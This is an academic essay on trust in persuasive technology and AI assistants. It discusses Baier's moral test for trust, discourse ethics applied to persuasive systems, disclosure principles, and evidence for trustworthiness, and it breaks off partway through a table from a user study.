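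Some of Nickel's evidence doesn't rule this out. He cites research that links anger to infants' attempts to master their physical surroundings, but a baby who is furious with a toy presumably has no idea what the toy is supposed to do. Nickel also accepts that gamblers get angry at coins and denies only that their anger is warranted, so his argument can't depend on anger alone. Experiments can record whether people feel betrayed by a product or a robot, but the feeling alone doesn't show what kind of expectation caused it.

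Nickel seems to be right that people have normative expectations of objects, but their frustration is a poor guide to when they have them. Someone whose new kettle doesn't heat will say that it should have worked, even though they have never used it before and so have no habit of relying on it. An office worker who has learned to use a fault in a program as a shortcut will be irritated when an update repairs the fault and disrupts her habit, though she would admit that the program was never supposed to behave that way.

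Nguyen's form of trust is harder to distinguish from habit. Ilgner's falling exercise looks very much like a way of forming a habit. If Kant's neighbours set their day by his walks without a second thought, they apparently trusted him on Nguyen's account, although Baier used them as an example of reliance without trust. Nguyen could reply that they had made Kant's walks part of their own functioning and so expected them in the relevant sense. But the office worker had also made the program's fault part of her own functioning, and she had no complaint when it disappeared.

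Some of what Nguyen calls trust may be a habit that resists questioning. His description of the attitude is still valuable, because a persuasive system can exploit it whether we call it trust or habit.

### What a persuader gains from unquestioning trust

Other people can change a shared list, whereas a calendar mostly shows people what they entered themselves. Nguyen and his spouse keep their shopping list in a Google document, and whichever of them is at the shop buys everything on it, so each can directly influence what the other does. Nguyen notes that Google could also affect their shopping by adding or deleting items. If manufacturers paid a company running such a list to secretly add a few products, its users might buy some of them before anyone noticed.

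Someone who trusts Google Search lets its ranking direct their attention, which Nguyen describes as outsourcing part of one's agency. The search engine's components come from thousands of researchers and institutions and keep changing, so the way a person looks for information can change without their knowing it. Social media networks have a similar effect when they amplify some posts and bury others.

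Nguyen's *How much should we trust technology?* (New Statesman, 2021) extends the argument to values. People who buy a Fitbit fitness tracker may want something as general as health, but if they accept its scores without question, the scores determine what they count as health. Nguyen uses the term "technological gullibility" for the tendency to adopt new devices too eagerly, without considering how they will change us.

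Unquestioning trust therefore gives a persuader direct access to a user's deliberation. A manipulator doesn't have to overcome the user's judgment, because the user has already set it aside, often for good reasons. Setting it aside is harmless with a seat-belt light, because a driver would gain nothing by reconsidering the case for seat belts each morning.

But unquestioning trust is the wrong attitude towards the conclusions of a chatbot that argues, even an honest one, because an argument is only useful as an argument if the listener weighs it. Users could trust the chatbot with a narrower job, such as quoting tax rates correctly, and keep questioning the rest. Nguyen's definition allows this, but such limited trust may not protect users much, because a chatbot can persuade them with accurate figures by choosing which ones to mention.

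*Caveat Usor*, a paper on trust in AI, accepts Nguyen's account but argues that users should combine trust with "epistemic vigilance". Vigilant users are ready to suspend their trust when they notice signs that a system is malfunctioning or unreliable. They don't look for such signs, because that would be incompatible with trusting the system.

This is sensible advice for someone using a navigation app, which may direct them to a road that doesn't exist. It is less helpful with a persuasive system, which may be working perfectly while it changes its user's mind. The warning sign might instead be a change in the user, such as a driver no longer minding being late. People can easily miss such a change when it happens over several months.

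### Trust without a decision to trust

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh offers a social-relational account of trust in robots. He thinks trust is more often already present in people's relationships than chosen by separate individuals after they assess the risks, as many theories imagine. In his view, people sometimes can't help trusting, even when they have good reasons not to. Robots can become part of these relationships. People may give a kind of "virtual trust" to a robot that appears to talk and act freely, and they may come to trust less humanlike machines by living with them. Trust also depends on culture, and people in some parts of the world may be more comfortable than others with robots that care for the elderly.

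This view explains well how someone can trust a friendly chatbot without deciding to, but it is less useful for judging whether they should. Coeckelbergh argues that a robot appears trustworthy if it plays the social game well, and that keeping up appearances is a normal part of that game for people as well as robots. But a dishonest persuader can be very good at keeping up appearances. For example, a companion chatbot that remembers a lonely user's birthday and then recommends a product is playing the game well. Coeckelbergh does recognise that people may trust some robots too much, and he recommends adjusting both the robots' appearance and people's expectations.

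Kiran and Verbeek (2010), in *Trusting our selves to technology*, give users a more active role. They object to treating people and technologies as separate things that only affect each other from outside, because this reduces trust to a choice between relying on technology and being suspicious of it. In their view, technologies help to make people who they are, so using a technology means trusting oneself to it. They don't think people must submit to this uncritically, since people can take an active part in how technology shapes them. They use the word "confidence" for the attitude of deliberately entrusting oneself to technology. Users who do this take on some responsibility for the influence they accept.

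The idea suits the person in Fogg's example who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating. They chose the influence, and they can stop using the device if they dislike its effects. The idea suits the chatbot's user much less well, because someone who thinks they are only looking up facts about the tax hasn't deliberately entrusted themselves to anything and can't take responsibility for an influence they don't know about. Even a deliberate choice may not be enough. Elisa may have chosen her app deliberately, but her illness could have shaped that choice.

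## The view that persuasive systems need the kind of trust given to people

Someone who willingly accepts a device's influence still has to assume it is pushing them in a good direction. Nickel's account of trust in cars and word processors leaves this out, because it covers only whether a thing does what it is supposed to do. In a joint paper, Nickel and Spahn argue that a persuasive system must also promote something its user values, so trusting such a system is in some ways like trusting a person.

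### The argument premise by premise

The paper is only four pages long and does not number its premises, but the argument has roughly these steps:

1. A persuasive system sends its user a message about what to do, in order to change how the user behaves.
2. To trust the system, the user must suppose that the behaviour it promotes is the right one.
3. Reliable functioning cannot guarantee this, because a system can perform exactly to specification while promoting the wrong behaviour.
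4. A persuasive system is therefore trustworthy only if it also matches its user's values.
5. Expecting someone to respect one's values or interests is typical of trust in people, whereas people usually expect only a certain performance from a technology.
6. Trust in a persuasive system is therefore more like trust in a person than like trust in other technology.

A car dashboard illustrates how a technology can send its user a message. Spahn (2011), in *Moralische Maschinen?*, a conference paper in German, describes the fuel-saving assistant in Honda's Insight Hybrid. The light behind the speedometer is green while the driver saves fuel and turns blue when the driver accelerates or brakes too hard. If the driver keeps up the economical style for long enough, plants grow on the display. An ordinary speedometer shows the car's speed and leaves the driver to judge it. Honda's display also rates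 how the driver reached that speed, and Spahn reads it as an instruction to drive less aggressively.

The claim about what users must suppose is more doubtful. Nickel and Spahn write that people trust the technology to "know" (their quotation marks) which behaviour is morally better and what might help them adopt it. But a driver who glances at the green light may believe nothing of the kind, and many drivers probably treat it as one more gauge. The claim better describes what people take for granted when they follow advice without checking it. A person with no opinion about the new tax who simply adopts the chatbot's view relies heavily on its authority. A driver who fastens a seat belt because the light is blinking hardly needs to do that, having already had good reasons to wear one.

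Nickel and Spahn hold that trust in a person has the same two parts as trust in a technology, but that the normative expectation has more moral content. We may suppose that the other person takes our interests into account, shares our moral values or has a moral obligation to us. Nickel and Spahn do not choose between these possibilities, but for persuasive systems they require only a match of values.

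This helps Nickel and Spahn answer the objection that machines have no motives. A fuel-saving assistant can weigh time against fuel as its driver would without caring about anyone. But this also makes trust in the assistant less like trust in people than it sounds. A colleague might happen to share all my values while being indifferent to me, and on Baier's account I could rely on that colleague but not trust them. I think Nickel and Spahn have shown that users have expectations of these systems like those they have of people, but a defender of the motive-based view could still insist that those expectations are really directed at the manufacturer.

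### Convincing people and working on them

Nickel and Spahn take their standard from discourse ethics, a theory that the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed. Its central idea, according to *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, is that a moral norm is valid only if the people it affects could justify it to one another in rational dialogue. The theory derives from Kant's ethics but replaces his single person reasoning alone with people who have to convince each other.

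In a passage quoted in *A heuristic model for collaborative practice*, Habermas distinguishes strategic action, which influences another person by threatening sanctions or promising rewards, from communicative action, which rationally motivates them through what the speaker says. Much persuasive technology is strategic in this sense. For example, the plants on Honda's display and the trophies in Elisa's calorie-counting app are small rewards.

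Nickel and Spahn connect this distinction to whether communication is symmetrical. In symmetrical communication, each party can evaluate the other's reasons and respond to them. Only sound arguments should count, nobody's authority may prevent criticism, and it must be possible for any party to end up changing their behaviour or moral beliefs. Asymmetrical communication leaves no room for reply. This is harmless when the aim is only to inform, as with a road sign that gives directions. When the aim is to change behaviour, Nickel and Spahn object that the speaker is using the listener as an instrument. The listener's agreement is then incidental, and talking to them becomes one technique among others, comparable to threatening them or giving them a drug.

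Persuasion falls somewhere between the two. Like strategic action, it relies on whatever changes behaviour efficiently, rather than mainly on arguments. But Nickel and Spahn think it also has a moral reason behind it, which the user shares or would share if fully rational. This describes persuasion at its best, and much advertising would not fit the description.

Spahn accepts that someone who judges actions by their consequences will look first at whether the light gets people to wear their seat belts. Even a philosopher who thinks that only reason can justify moral claims need not object to the light, because people often fail to do what they know is right, and a reminder can help them do it. The objection comes from a further demand, which Spahn associates with Kant, that an action is moral only if insight into its moral point helped to motivate it. On that view, a driver who saves fuel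 to grow plants on a screen is doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

Spahn also asks whether people who get used to such prompts will think less for themselves, or whether the prompts will make moral choices more visible in daily life. He leaves the question open, and doubts whether the standards for parliamentary debate apply to everyday technology at all. His doubt seems justified for the seat-belt light, but less so for a chatbot that argues about taxes, because parliaments debate taxes too.

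### Four claims behind a blinking light

Habermas holds that speakers implicitly claim that what they say is comprehensible and true, that they are being truthful, and that it is legitimate to say it in the circumstances. Spahn derives ethical guidelines for persuasive technology partly from this analysis in his longer paper, *And lead us (not) into persuasion…?* (2012). In his German paper, he summarises how designers can apply the claims. There he puts the seat-belt light's message into words as "You are not wearing your seat belt. Please put it on!", which can be tested against the claims.

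The light is comprehensible only if drivers can understand it at a glance, because they shouldn't have to study it while driving. Spahn points out that such brevity can reduce precision and lead to misunderstandings. A driver who has never seen the symbol might think it means the airbag is faulty.

The seat-belt light's message is true if someone in the seat is unbelted, and false if a heavy shopping bag has set off the sensor. A home energy meter would probably persuade people more effectively if it exaggerated their consumption, but Spahn says it must display the real figure, which users can verify in kilowatt-hours or euros. An animated character that calls out "Super! Keep it up!" may also work better than a number, but nobody can tell whether its praise is true without knowing what level of consumption counts as super and who decided that. Honda's green light is hard to check for the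 same reason.

Truthfulness requires speakers to assert only what they really believe. This is one of Habermas's rules for discourse, which *May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent?* applies to design research. A seat-belt light has no beliefs, and Spahn rejects attributing intentions to technological artefacts, so he looks instead at the intentions of the designer, manufacturer or deployer. Users must be able to trust that the persuasion is in their interest. The light meets this requirement fairly easily, because even a manufacturer that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would want its customers to survive a crash. Software that steers shoppers towards the most expensive product is a more difficult case, because the half-truths and exaggerations that help to sell things are hard to reconcile with truthfulness.

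Legitimacy, which Spahn's German paper calls appropriateness, is the hardest claim to assess. It concerns whether persuasion is the right means, given that a designer could also leave people alone or force them. Brey (2006), in *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology*, gives an example of force from the mid-1970s, when American law briefly required cars that would not start until the people in them had fastened their seat belts. A blinking light is much milder, but the four claims cannot show that it is the right amount of pressure. Spahn admits this and says that designers need wider ethical principles. Discourse ethics can even permit compulsion if people have agreed to it through a rational process, such as legislation in a democratic parliament.

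### Guidelines for designers

*Ethical Challenges in Emerging Applications of Persuasive Technology* (Timmer, Kool and van Est, 2015) reports advice from Spahn's longer paper that designers should tell users that a system is trying to persuade them, and should get their consent. Spahn also advises giving users as much autonomy as possible, for instance by letting them set their own goals or decide which persuasive methods the system may use.

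This works well for someone who buys an app for private use. Timmer and colleagues are more worried about the workplace. They discuss Daimler's FleetBoard, which uses GPS to record how truck drivers drive and gives them feedback to help them use less fuel. A driver may agree to this to help the environment, but the fleet manager may mainly want to save money, and can use the same data to check the driver's breaks and downtime. A driver who had known that might have refused. The oil company BP offered its staff activity trackers and a "Million Step Challenge", where they could earn points towards cheaper health insurance. Participation was voluntary, but employees on a tight budget may not have felt free to decline.

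Timmer and colleagues conclude that users and providers should agree on the goal, and that persuasion is most objectionable when it is compulsory and serves a goal the user rejects. They add that consent becomes harder to obtain when persuasion moves into the background. For example, a system for better sleep might change the colour of the bedroom lamps, and earlier research found that lighting can influence people who pay it little attention. They mention a proposal by Spahn and two colleagues for an information leaflet that explains a system's goals and methods.

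A leaflet would help, because consent makes the arrangement fairer, but consenting to persuasion is different from being convinced. The truck driver could read the whole leaflet, agree to the feedback and still never hear a reason for braking more gently, because consent doesn't make the feedback any more of a conversation.

### The sincerity requirement

Nickel and Spahn say that designers must find an effective mechanism and also make sure that the system promotes "a moral value that the user does or would in principle agree upon". They call this the sincerity requirement. The name is a little misleading, because sincerity ordinarily means truthfulness. A manufacturer could fail the requirement while being completely open about promoting a value that its customers reject, or meet it while secretly promoting one that they share.

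The words "does or would" allow two readings. If actual agreement is enough, Elisa's calorie-counting app may pass, because she does want to lose weight, provided that counts as a value of the relevant kind. If the test is what she would agree to when fully rational, the app probably fails. The second reading protects her better, but it also gives designers an excuse, since almost anyone who wants to change other people's behaviour believes those people would agree if they thought about it properly. Nickel and Spahn don't say which reading takes priority when the two conflict.

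In practice, designers, manufacturers or deployers usually guess at users' values in advance and build the guess into the product. Nickel and Spahn see three disadvantages in this. One is the heavy burden on designers, who have to anticipate both what users value and how they would want to act on it in every situation. The makers of a fuel-saving assistant would have to foresee the driver late for a flight, the driver with a sick child, and many others.

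Even when a persuasive system guesses well about its users, they can't answer it without a reverse channel. Nickel and Spahn think such a channel matters because it respects the judgment of both sides, and because people often disagree about how to balance values in a particular case. Two drivers may care equally about the environment but disagree about whether protecting it is worth arriving ten minutes late.

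The remaining disadvantage is that users cannot test whether the system deserves their trust. We can test an ordinary tool by using it, and we test people by occasionally saying what we expect and seeing whether they take account of it. A driver who uses a system with fixed values for a year will learn whether it saves fuel, and may notice that it never makes allowances for appointments, but cannot raise the matter with the system and see whether it responds.

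This last point is the most original of the three, though Nickel and Spahn make the test sound more reliable than it is. They say that a person who adapts to our expectations evidently has our interests at heart. But a good salesman also adapts, by listening to what a customer wants and then describing the same car in those terms. A persuasive system could likewise use what people say about their values to find out what will persuade them, so its responsiveness is only weak evidence of trustworthiness unless users can also learn what it is designed to achieve.

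### Systems that adapt and can be answered

Nickel and Spahn recommend making the systems themselves more flexible, so that they respond to users' preferences and values. They contrast this with participatory design, in which future users help develop a product. Spahn thinks participatory design comes closer to the ideal of hearing everyone concerned than guessing their views does, but it is costly. It also makes the relationship between designer and user more equal, but the finished product may be as unresponsive as before.

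Spahn's own suggestions are fairly modest. Users should always be able to switch off, ignore or adjust the persuasive parts of a system. They might choose how often a program reminds them, how persistently it tries to persuade them and how severe the "sanctions" are when they do the wrong thing. Later systems have gone much further in adapting to their users, with mixed results.

Such controls are worth having, but they fall well short of symmetrical communication. A driver who turns off the fuel-saving display rejects the advice without responding to it. Reducing the number of reminders changes the system's method but not its aim. A more responsive assistant would let the driver explain that she is late for a hospital appointment, and would then recommend the fastest safe route.

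Nickel and Spahn's proposal also limits how far systems may adapt to users, though they don't discuss this limit. They want systems to adapt "while nonetheless striving to achieve the desired social value", so the assistant may learn when its driver is in a hurry, but it will go on promoting fuel saving. That is sensible policy, but it is hard to reconcile with their demand that the outcome of a discussion about values be open to both sides.

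### Whether systems without reasons fall outside the standard

Linder (2014), in *Are persuasive technologies really able to communicate?*, argues that discourse ethics suits only a few persuasive strategies. In a discourse, people use reasons and arguments to try to reach a mutual understanding, and most persuasive technology provides neither. Every participant has to accept the rules of discourse as preconditions, but a system that merely rewards or reminds people is not obviously a participant, so it might not make sense to apply those rules to it. Linder adds that discourse ethics would have to examine the designer's intentions and reasons, and that disclosing these often conflicts with the purpose of persuading or manipulating someone.

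Nickel and Spahn can accept most of this. They acknowledge that designers have made most persuasive systems closer to asymmetrical communication. The absence of reasons may show that these systems fail to meet the standard, but the standard could still apply to them. A manager isn't excused from explaining his orders just because he never does. Linder also proposes ways to design systems that meet the basic requirements of discourse ethics, which would make little sense if those requirements did not apply.

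The reply works best for systems that plainly convey a message. The seat-belt light comes with no explanation, but the reason for it is common knowledge, and drivers who want to question it can easily look up the evidence. The reply works less well for a cafeteria counter or a bedroom lamp, which may influence people without conveying anything. Spahn defines communication very broadly, as any transfer of meaning through symbols, and leaves open whether the word is a metaphor when applied to machines. If it is a metaphor, Linder has a good case against testing the lamp for comprehensibility and truth.

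But Nickel and Spahn's complaint about strategic action would still apply. They object to changing people's behaviour without regard for their judgment, and they compare this to threats and drugs, neither of which has to convey an argument. The same criticism can apply to a lamp that someone has set up to influence a guest without the guest's knowledge, whether or not the lamp communicates. Linder's objection therefore seems to limit the use of the four validity claims more than it limits the demand for respect behind them.

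### The chatbot that answers every objection

The objection also applies to fewer systems now that language models exist. When Linder wrote, most persuasive systems could offer only a light, a score or a stock phrase. *Must Read* (2025), a survey of research on computational persuasion, describes how language models can pick up subtle cues from context and generate persuasive text on open-ended subjects. The campaign's chatbot can keep giving reasons for the new tax and reply to whatever its user says against them.

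Suppose the user says the tax would ruin her bakery. The chatbot replies that small businesses are exempt. She points out that the exemption ends after two years, and the chatbot concedes this and turns to how the tax would help the local hospital. She has received a fuller hearing than many human canvassers would have given her. But the campaign has set the chatbot to win support for the tax, and nothing she says can change that goal.

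Whether this conversation is symmetrical depends on which part of Nickel and Spahn's account we use. They first say that symmetrical communication allows each party to evaluate and respond to the reasons, and that a private response is enough. The baker can do this, but so can anyone who reads a leaflet critically. Later they ask for a reverse channel and for both sides to be able to adjust their positions. The conversation doesn't meet this standard, because the chatbot can adjust its arguments but not the position they support.

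The stricter version seems closer to the concerns of discourse ethics. According to *From the philosophy of history to formal pragmatics*, Habermas thinks of strategic action as the pursuit of fixed ends by efficient means, directed at a rational opponent. This describes the chatbot well. The baker offered her objection as a reason to reconsider the tax, but it mainly helped the chatbot select a better argument. The same reply about exemptions could have been a fair answer in an open discussion, and she could not tell from reading it whether the chatbot was acting strategically.

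The stricter version, which requires every exchange about values to be open to both sides, would rule out barristers and election canvassers as well as the chatbot. A barrister argues for one side whatever the other side says, and few people think this wrong, because everyone in court knows the barrister's role and somebody else is there to reply. It may be more reasonable to ask for symmetry in a public debate as a whole, where opposing advocates answer each other, than in each conversation within it.

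The baker, though, is alone with the chatbot and has no advocate. Jacobs notes that computers don't get tired or discouraged as human persuaders do, so the baker will probably tire first, if she is willing to argue with a machine at all. A canvasser who heard the same objection at twenty doors might also begin to doubt the policy and say so back at the office. The campaign could do some of the same by having the chatbot pass serious objections to campaign staff, who can change the policy. The baker could then answer the people who chose the chatbot's aim, even if she could not change that aim during the conversation.

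A system would not always be better if it gave up its aim whenever a user objected. Someone who installs an app to stop drinking may want it to keep discouraging them even when they argue at midnight for one more glass. They chose the aim when sober, and they can reconsider it the next morning. The baker had no chance to choose the chatbot's aim, because the campaign had set it before the conversation began.

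## The view that trust must survive full knowledge and rest on evidence

Someone who installs an app to stop drinking could probably read a full account of how it works and keep using it. The baker might well stop talking to the campaign's chatbot if she learned that it was using her objections to choose better arguments. Annette Baier based a moral test for trust on this kind of difference, and other writers have since applied it to technology. A related group of writers asks what evidence users need, since an open and well-meaning system can still give bad advice.

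### What each side is counting on

Baier objected to the common assumption that trust is always good, because trust can help exploitation run smoothly. Her main example is an old-fashioned marriage in which the husband trusts his wife to care for the children. He may rely on her love for them, but he may also count on her fear of losing her home and income if she displeases him, while she counts on his not noticing what she does behind his back. The marriage can last for years whether it depends on her love for the children or on her fear and his failure to notice.

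Baier asks what would happen if a husband and wife each learned what the other was counting on. The wife would have a reason to look for ways out of her husband's power if she discovered that he relied on her fear, and he would start to look more carefully if he learned that she relied on his failure to notice things. Love and professional pride are different. People don't usually stop loving their children, for example, when they learn that someone is counting on that love. On Baier's account, a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other learned of this reliance.

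Baier mentions several limits of the test. Citizens can reasonably trust intelligence officers who keep secrets from them. A terrible relationship might pass if one person is too servile to resent being exploited. The test also considers only two people at a time, although most trust belongs to a wider network. And inspecting a healthy relationship may damage it, so Baier suggests using the test only where some distrust already exists. That advice suits a marriage better than a relationship with a company, because a company can't feel hurt by the inspection.

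*Is Trust between AI Institutions and the Public “Morally Rotten?”* (Carter, 2020) applies the test to companies that develop AI. Its main example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which data about Facebook users was used for targeted advertising during the 2016 US election. Carter cites Shoshana Zuboff's criticism that Facebook waited for the anger to pass, and infers that the company was relying on the public to forget. People who knew this would be less inclined to forget, so the relationship fails the test. The reasoning is sound if Facebook did rely on forgetfulness, but Carter infers this only from the company's behaviour after the scandal. One company's behaviour is also weak evidence about a whole industry.

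### Habits that users would choose

Brennan (2021), in *Trust as a Test for Unethical Persuasive Design*, uses a slightly different version of Baier's test, under which a trust relationship is immoral if learning what others do with our trust would lead us to stop trusting them. Baier's version concerns what others rely on in us.

The difference between Baier's version and Brennan's matters for products that work by creating habits. Brennan defines a habit as behaviour that has become partly subconscious, so that people no longer reflect on whether to stop. Knowledge may not weaken such a habit. Many gamblers understand how slot machines keep them playing and still play. Baier's version gives an unclear answer in this case, because the quality the casino relies on persists even when gamblers know about it. Brennan's version gives a clearer answer, because gamblers can lose all trust in a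 casino and still be unable to stay away.

Brennan discusses three techniques that build such habits. Variable rewards arrive unpredictably, as when someone refreshes a social media page and only sometimes finds something interesting. Fear of missing out keeps people checking in case their friends are doing something without them. Social approval, such as a count of "likes", gives them a reason to post and then to come back.

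Brennan argues that these techniques are wrong when they betray or erode users' trust, typically by leading people into habits that help the company's profits but not their own wellbeing. Suppose a user thinks a social network sends her notifications to keep her in touch with friends. If she learned that the company timed them to bring her back whenever she began to lose interest, she would have good reason to stop trusting them, even if every notification was accurate. Brennan adds that the damage can spread to the user's wider social circle.

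The same techniques can pass the test in a quit-smoking app. Suppose the app sends encouragement at unpredictable times and lets friends congratulate the user on each week without a cigarette. A smoker who learned exactly how this worked might like the app more, because they want help from something stronger than their own willpower. Brennan thinks that for people trying to break a bad habit, knowing that a tool uses persuasive design is a reason to use it.

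An app with a welcome aim can still lose its users' trust. *A touching app voice thinking about ethics of persuasive technology*, a study of real quit-smoking apps, describes problems with truthfulness, including figures that users may take to be more exact than they are. A user who is told that he has regained eleven hours of life might keep the app but stop believing the number if he learned that the developer had calculated it from a population average. *Digital Wellness and Persuasive Technologies* (2021) points out that the success of wellbeing apps is still measured mainly by how much they influence behaviour. An app could do well on that measure even if it got someone to exercise through an injury.

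It can also be hard to say who has betrayed the user. Brennan accepts that there may be no single betrayer, since the trust is not only between a designer and a user. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, raises a similar problem for critics who call online influence manipulative. Standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude, which these critics often cannot identify when an algorithm selects posts and advertisements. Baier's test may help here because if a feed has learned to show worried people alarming posts, and the company's income depends on this, then the company relies on their worry whether or not anyone planned it.

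### When disclosure would spoil the effect

Baier and Brennan ask what would happen if people knew, but designers have to decide what to tell them. In 1999, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed an early set of ethical principles for persuasive technology. Their disclosure principle requires designers to reveal their motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless doing so would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. They made the exception because persuasion often works less well when people notice it. For example, buyers are more likely to believe an independent testimonial about a used car than the seller's own claims.

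This exception could excuse many of the practices that Baier's test rules out. If revealing a method would ruin its effect, one likely reason is that users would object to the method. The designer also decides whether the goal is ethical enough to justify secrecy, and has an interest in the answer.

However, disclosure can spoil an effect that users don't object to. A running app might hide the remaining distance because some runners slow down when they see it. Runners could agree to this in advance without knowing which runs it will affect. They would understand the method and its purpose, so the arrangement would pass Baier's test even though some details stayed hidden. It seems defensible to hide details that users have agreed not to see, but not to hide the system's purpose.

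Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander do not allow designers to lie, even for a good cause. They imagine a bathroom scale that tells a teenage girl she weighs less than she does, to reduce her risk of an eating disorder. If she discovers the truth, she may stop believing any persuasive technology. They also propose a golden rule, that designers should never try to persuade people of anything the designers themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. This rule may not protect Elisa, because the developer of her calorie-counting app may enjoy dieting and consent to its methods, whereas Baier's test depends on how Elisa would react.

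### Two things to trust, and two conditions

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask when users are justified in trusting AI assistants that plan and act for them. All six authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so they were writing about products like their employer's. They argue that users trust both the assistant and its developer, and that both must meet conditions of competence and alignment.

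An assistant is competent if it has the abilities it needs for its job, and aligned if it fits its user's values and interests. A developer needs skill to build a competent assistant, and also needs the right motives and commitments to build an aligned one.

Separating these conditions makes it easier to see what has gone wrong. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant trained on an internet forum where non-experts discuss illness. It gives convincing but unsafe advice, although its developer may have wanted only to help patients. An assistant that books hotels from companies that have paid for preference is doing what its developer designed it to do. Better training data might fix the medical assistant, but fixing the booking assistant requires changing the developer's incentives or the rules.

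Manzini and colleagues accept that AI systems have no motives and cannot truly betray anyone. They still think "trust" can apply to these systems, because complex and autonomous systems are unpredictable and trust always involves uncertainty. This argument is not very strong, because the weather is also unpredictable, and that doesn't make it something we can trust in the same sense as a person. But their conditions for trust don't depend on this argument, and someone who thinks only people can be trusted could use the same conditions to decide when to rely on an assistant.

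Manzini and colleagues mostly use "justified" trust to mean trust that fits the evidence a person has, even if that evidence is a skilfully forged safety certificate. They propose gathering evidence at three levels because people have to act on what is available to them.

Developers should test how an assistant affects its users, as well as how capable it is. A friendly manner may lead users to assume that the assistant shares their interests, though a friendly tutor might also help a child with calculus without creating any false beliefs. Tests before release cannot reveal every effect, because people will use the assistant in ways that nobody expected.

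Evidence about the organisation should therefore show how the developer deals with risks. The developer might have an internal review body, testers who work independently of the product team, and a process for monitoring the product after release. It should also make claims precise enough for others to prove false, such as "we never use your mood to decide when to send a notification". A claim like "we care about your wellbeing" is too vague to disprove.

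Companies also have commercial reasons to present themselves well, and Manzini and colleagues mention tobacco firms that misled customers about smoking. The researchers therefore want regulators, auditors and professional bodies to check what developers say and give users a way to seek redress. Even these measures would be only a sign of trustworthiness, since nobody can remove every uncertainty about a complex system.

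Evidence about alignment seems to be the scarcer kind. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that research often emphasised technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations. A robustness test, for example, can show that an assistant keeps working under unusual conditions, but not whom it serves when its user and deployer want different things.

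### A good record that hides a conflict

Suppose the exercise app that a hospital gives its patients and an insurer pays for makes 100 recommendations to people with back pain. In 90 cases, exercise at home is both the best treatment and the cheapest, and the app recommends it. In the other 10, the patient needs a physiotherapist, whom the insurer would have to pay. The app recommends a physiotherapist in 2 of these cases and more exercise at home in the other 8.

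The patients got good advice 92 times out of 100, so the app looks 92% reliable. But when their interests conflicted with the insurer's, it failed them 8 times out of 10, or 80% of the time. The overall figure is an average of the two kinds of case, weighted by how common they are:

0.90 × 100% + 0.10 × 20% = 92%

The app's overall score rises as conflicts become rarer. If only 1 case in 100 involved a conflict and the app behaved as before, it would score 99.2%. The developer could also raise the score by adding easy recommendations. With 900 sensible reminders to stand up and stretch, the app would have given good advice 992 times out of 1,000, but the same 8 patients would still not have seen a physiotherapist.

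An app that makes unintended errors in 8% of cases, whatever the treatment costs, would also score 92%, so the overall record cannot distinguish it from the insurer's app. Testing both apps on fifty cases in which the patient needs a physiotherapist would show the difference, because the first app would fail in about 4 and the insurer's app in about 40.

Patients cannot easily make this comparison, because each sees only a few recommendations and may not know which ones save the insurer money. A patient whose back still hurts after a month of exercises may never find out that a physiotherapist would have helped.

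A developer who had trained the app mostly on patients who recovered through exercise might produce the same 8 failures by accident, so the pattern does not prove that the insurer asked for biased advice. It also does not show that patients should delete the app, which may be much better than no advice. If they knew which advice the conflict of interest affected, they could follow the app's exercises and ask a doctor whether to see a specialist.

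### Why a true belief is not enough

Nickel argues that people who design or deploy a technology should give users sound evidence that it deserves their trust. He contrasts this with a common view that designers should make a technology reliable and then use whatever means work best to convince people that it is. Under that view, the deployer of a persuasive system could use some of its persuasive techniques to win trust in the others.

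One objection is that most people are bad at reasoning about risk. For example, they tend to value eliminating a risk more than reducing a larger one by the same amount. Nickel replies that useful evidence need not involve probabilities. Users can understand that an authority will punish the maker if the product fails, or that independent people who share their values have staked their reputations on the product. Either fact gives users a reason to think that the maker has an interest in serving their interests.

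Another objection comes from a problem in Plato's *Meno*. A traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who can justify the belief. If a technology is trustworthy and its users believe this, it is not obvious what they gain from also having evidence.

Nickel answers partly that unsupported beliefs are easily overturned. He imagines joining a social network only because his friends have had no trouble with its privacy settings. One of them then reports that her private details have become public and blames the software, although she made the mistake herself. With no other evidence, he may stop trusting a good site. If he knew that an independent body had checked it, he might hesitate before doing so.

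This shows that evidence can protect trust from false alarms, but it can also keep people trusting a system when an alarm is justified. If the software had really been at fault, the certificate might have led him to dismiss his friend's warning. Evidence therefore has to address the specific reasons for doubt. A certificate based on the 92% figure would give patients more confidence in the insurer's app but no information about the cases that should worry them.

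Nickel also argues that respecting people means letting them make important decisions freely and with relevant information, even if they can't calculate risks like an expert. For persuasive technology, this is the more important reason, because a deployer who wins users' trust by other means has already bypassed the judgment users need to assess the system.

Baier would not accept the threat of punishment as a basis for trust. She argues again in her 1991 Tanner lectures that fear of being caught supports only reliance. Many users would be content with an insurer that treated them well out of fear, but fear restrains the insurer only when it expects someone to notice bad treatment, and the 8 bad recommendations are hard to notice.

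The lectures raise a further difficulty for basing trust on evidence. Trusting someone involves giving them discretion, which includes waiting a while before asking them to account for what they have done. Someone who checks everything has replaced trust with supervision. Manzini and colleagues partly accept this, since they think people with more evidence have less need for trust. A patient may have confidence in a hospital because of its rules and qualifications without knowing anything about the staff's motives. For commercial systems that influence people, replacing trust with confidence of this kind is probably an improvement.

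### What a more open screen does to trust

In *Assessing Trustworthiness in Persuasive Prototypes* (2025), Rahman and Adaji tested whether open design makes people trust persuasive apps more. They consulted 14 interface design experts and then made two versions of some screens from health, shopping and education apps.

One version explained why the app had recommended a book and let users grant permissions separately. It gave subscription options equal prominence and included a clear button for skipping them. It also displayed a data-protection icon and let users download or delete their data. The other version gave no reason for its recommendation and presented its terms, which users could not decline, in a long block of text. The button for closing its subscription offer was small and faint, and it included no information about data security.

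The researchers recruited 449 people online who had used persuasive technology before, and measured their trust on a seven-point scale. The average ratings were almost the same:

| Feature | Open version | Other version | Judged the open version more ethical and trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 5.2 | 5.1 | 65.7% |
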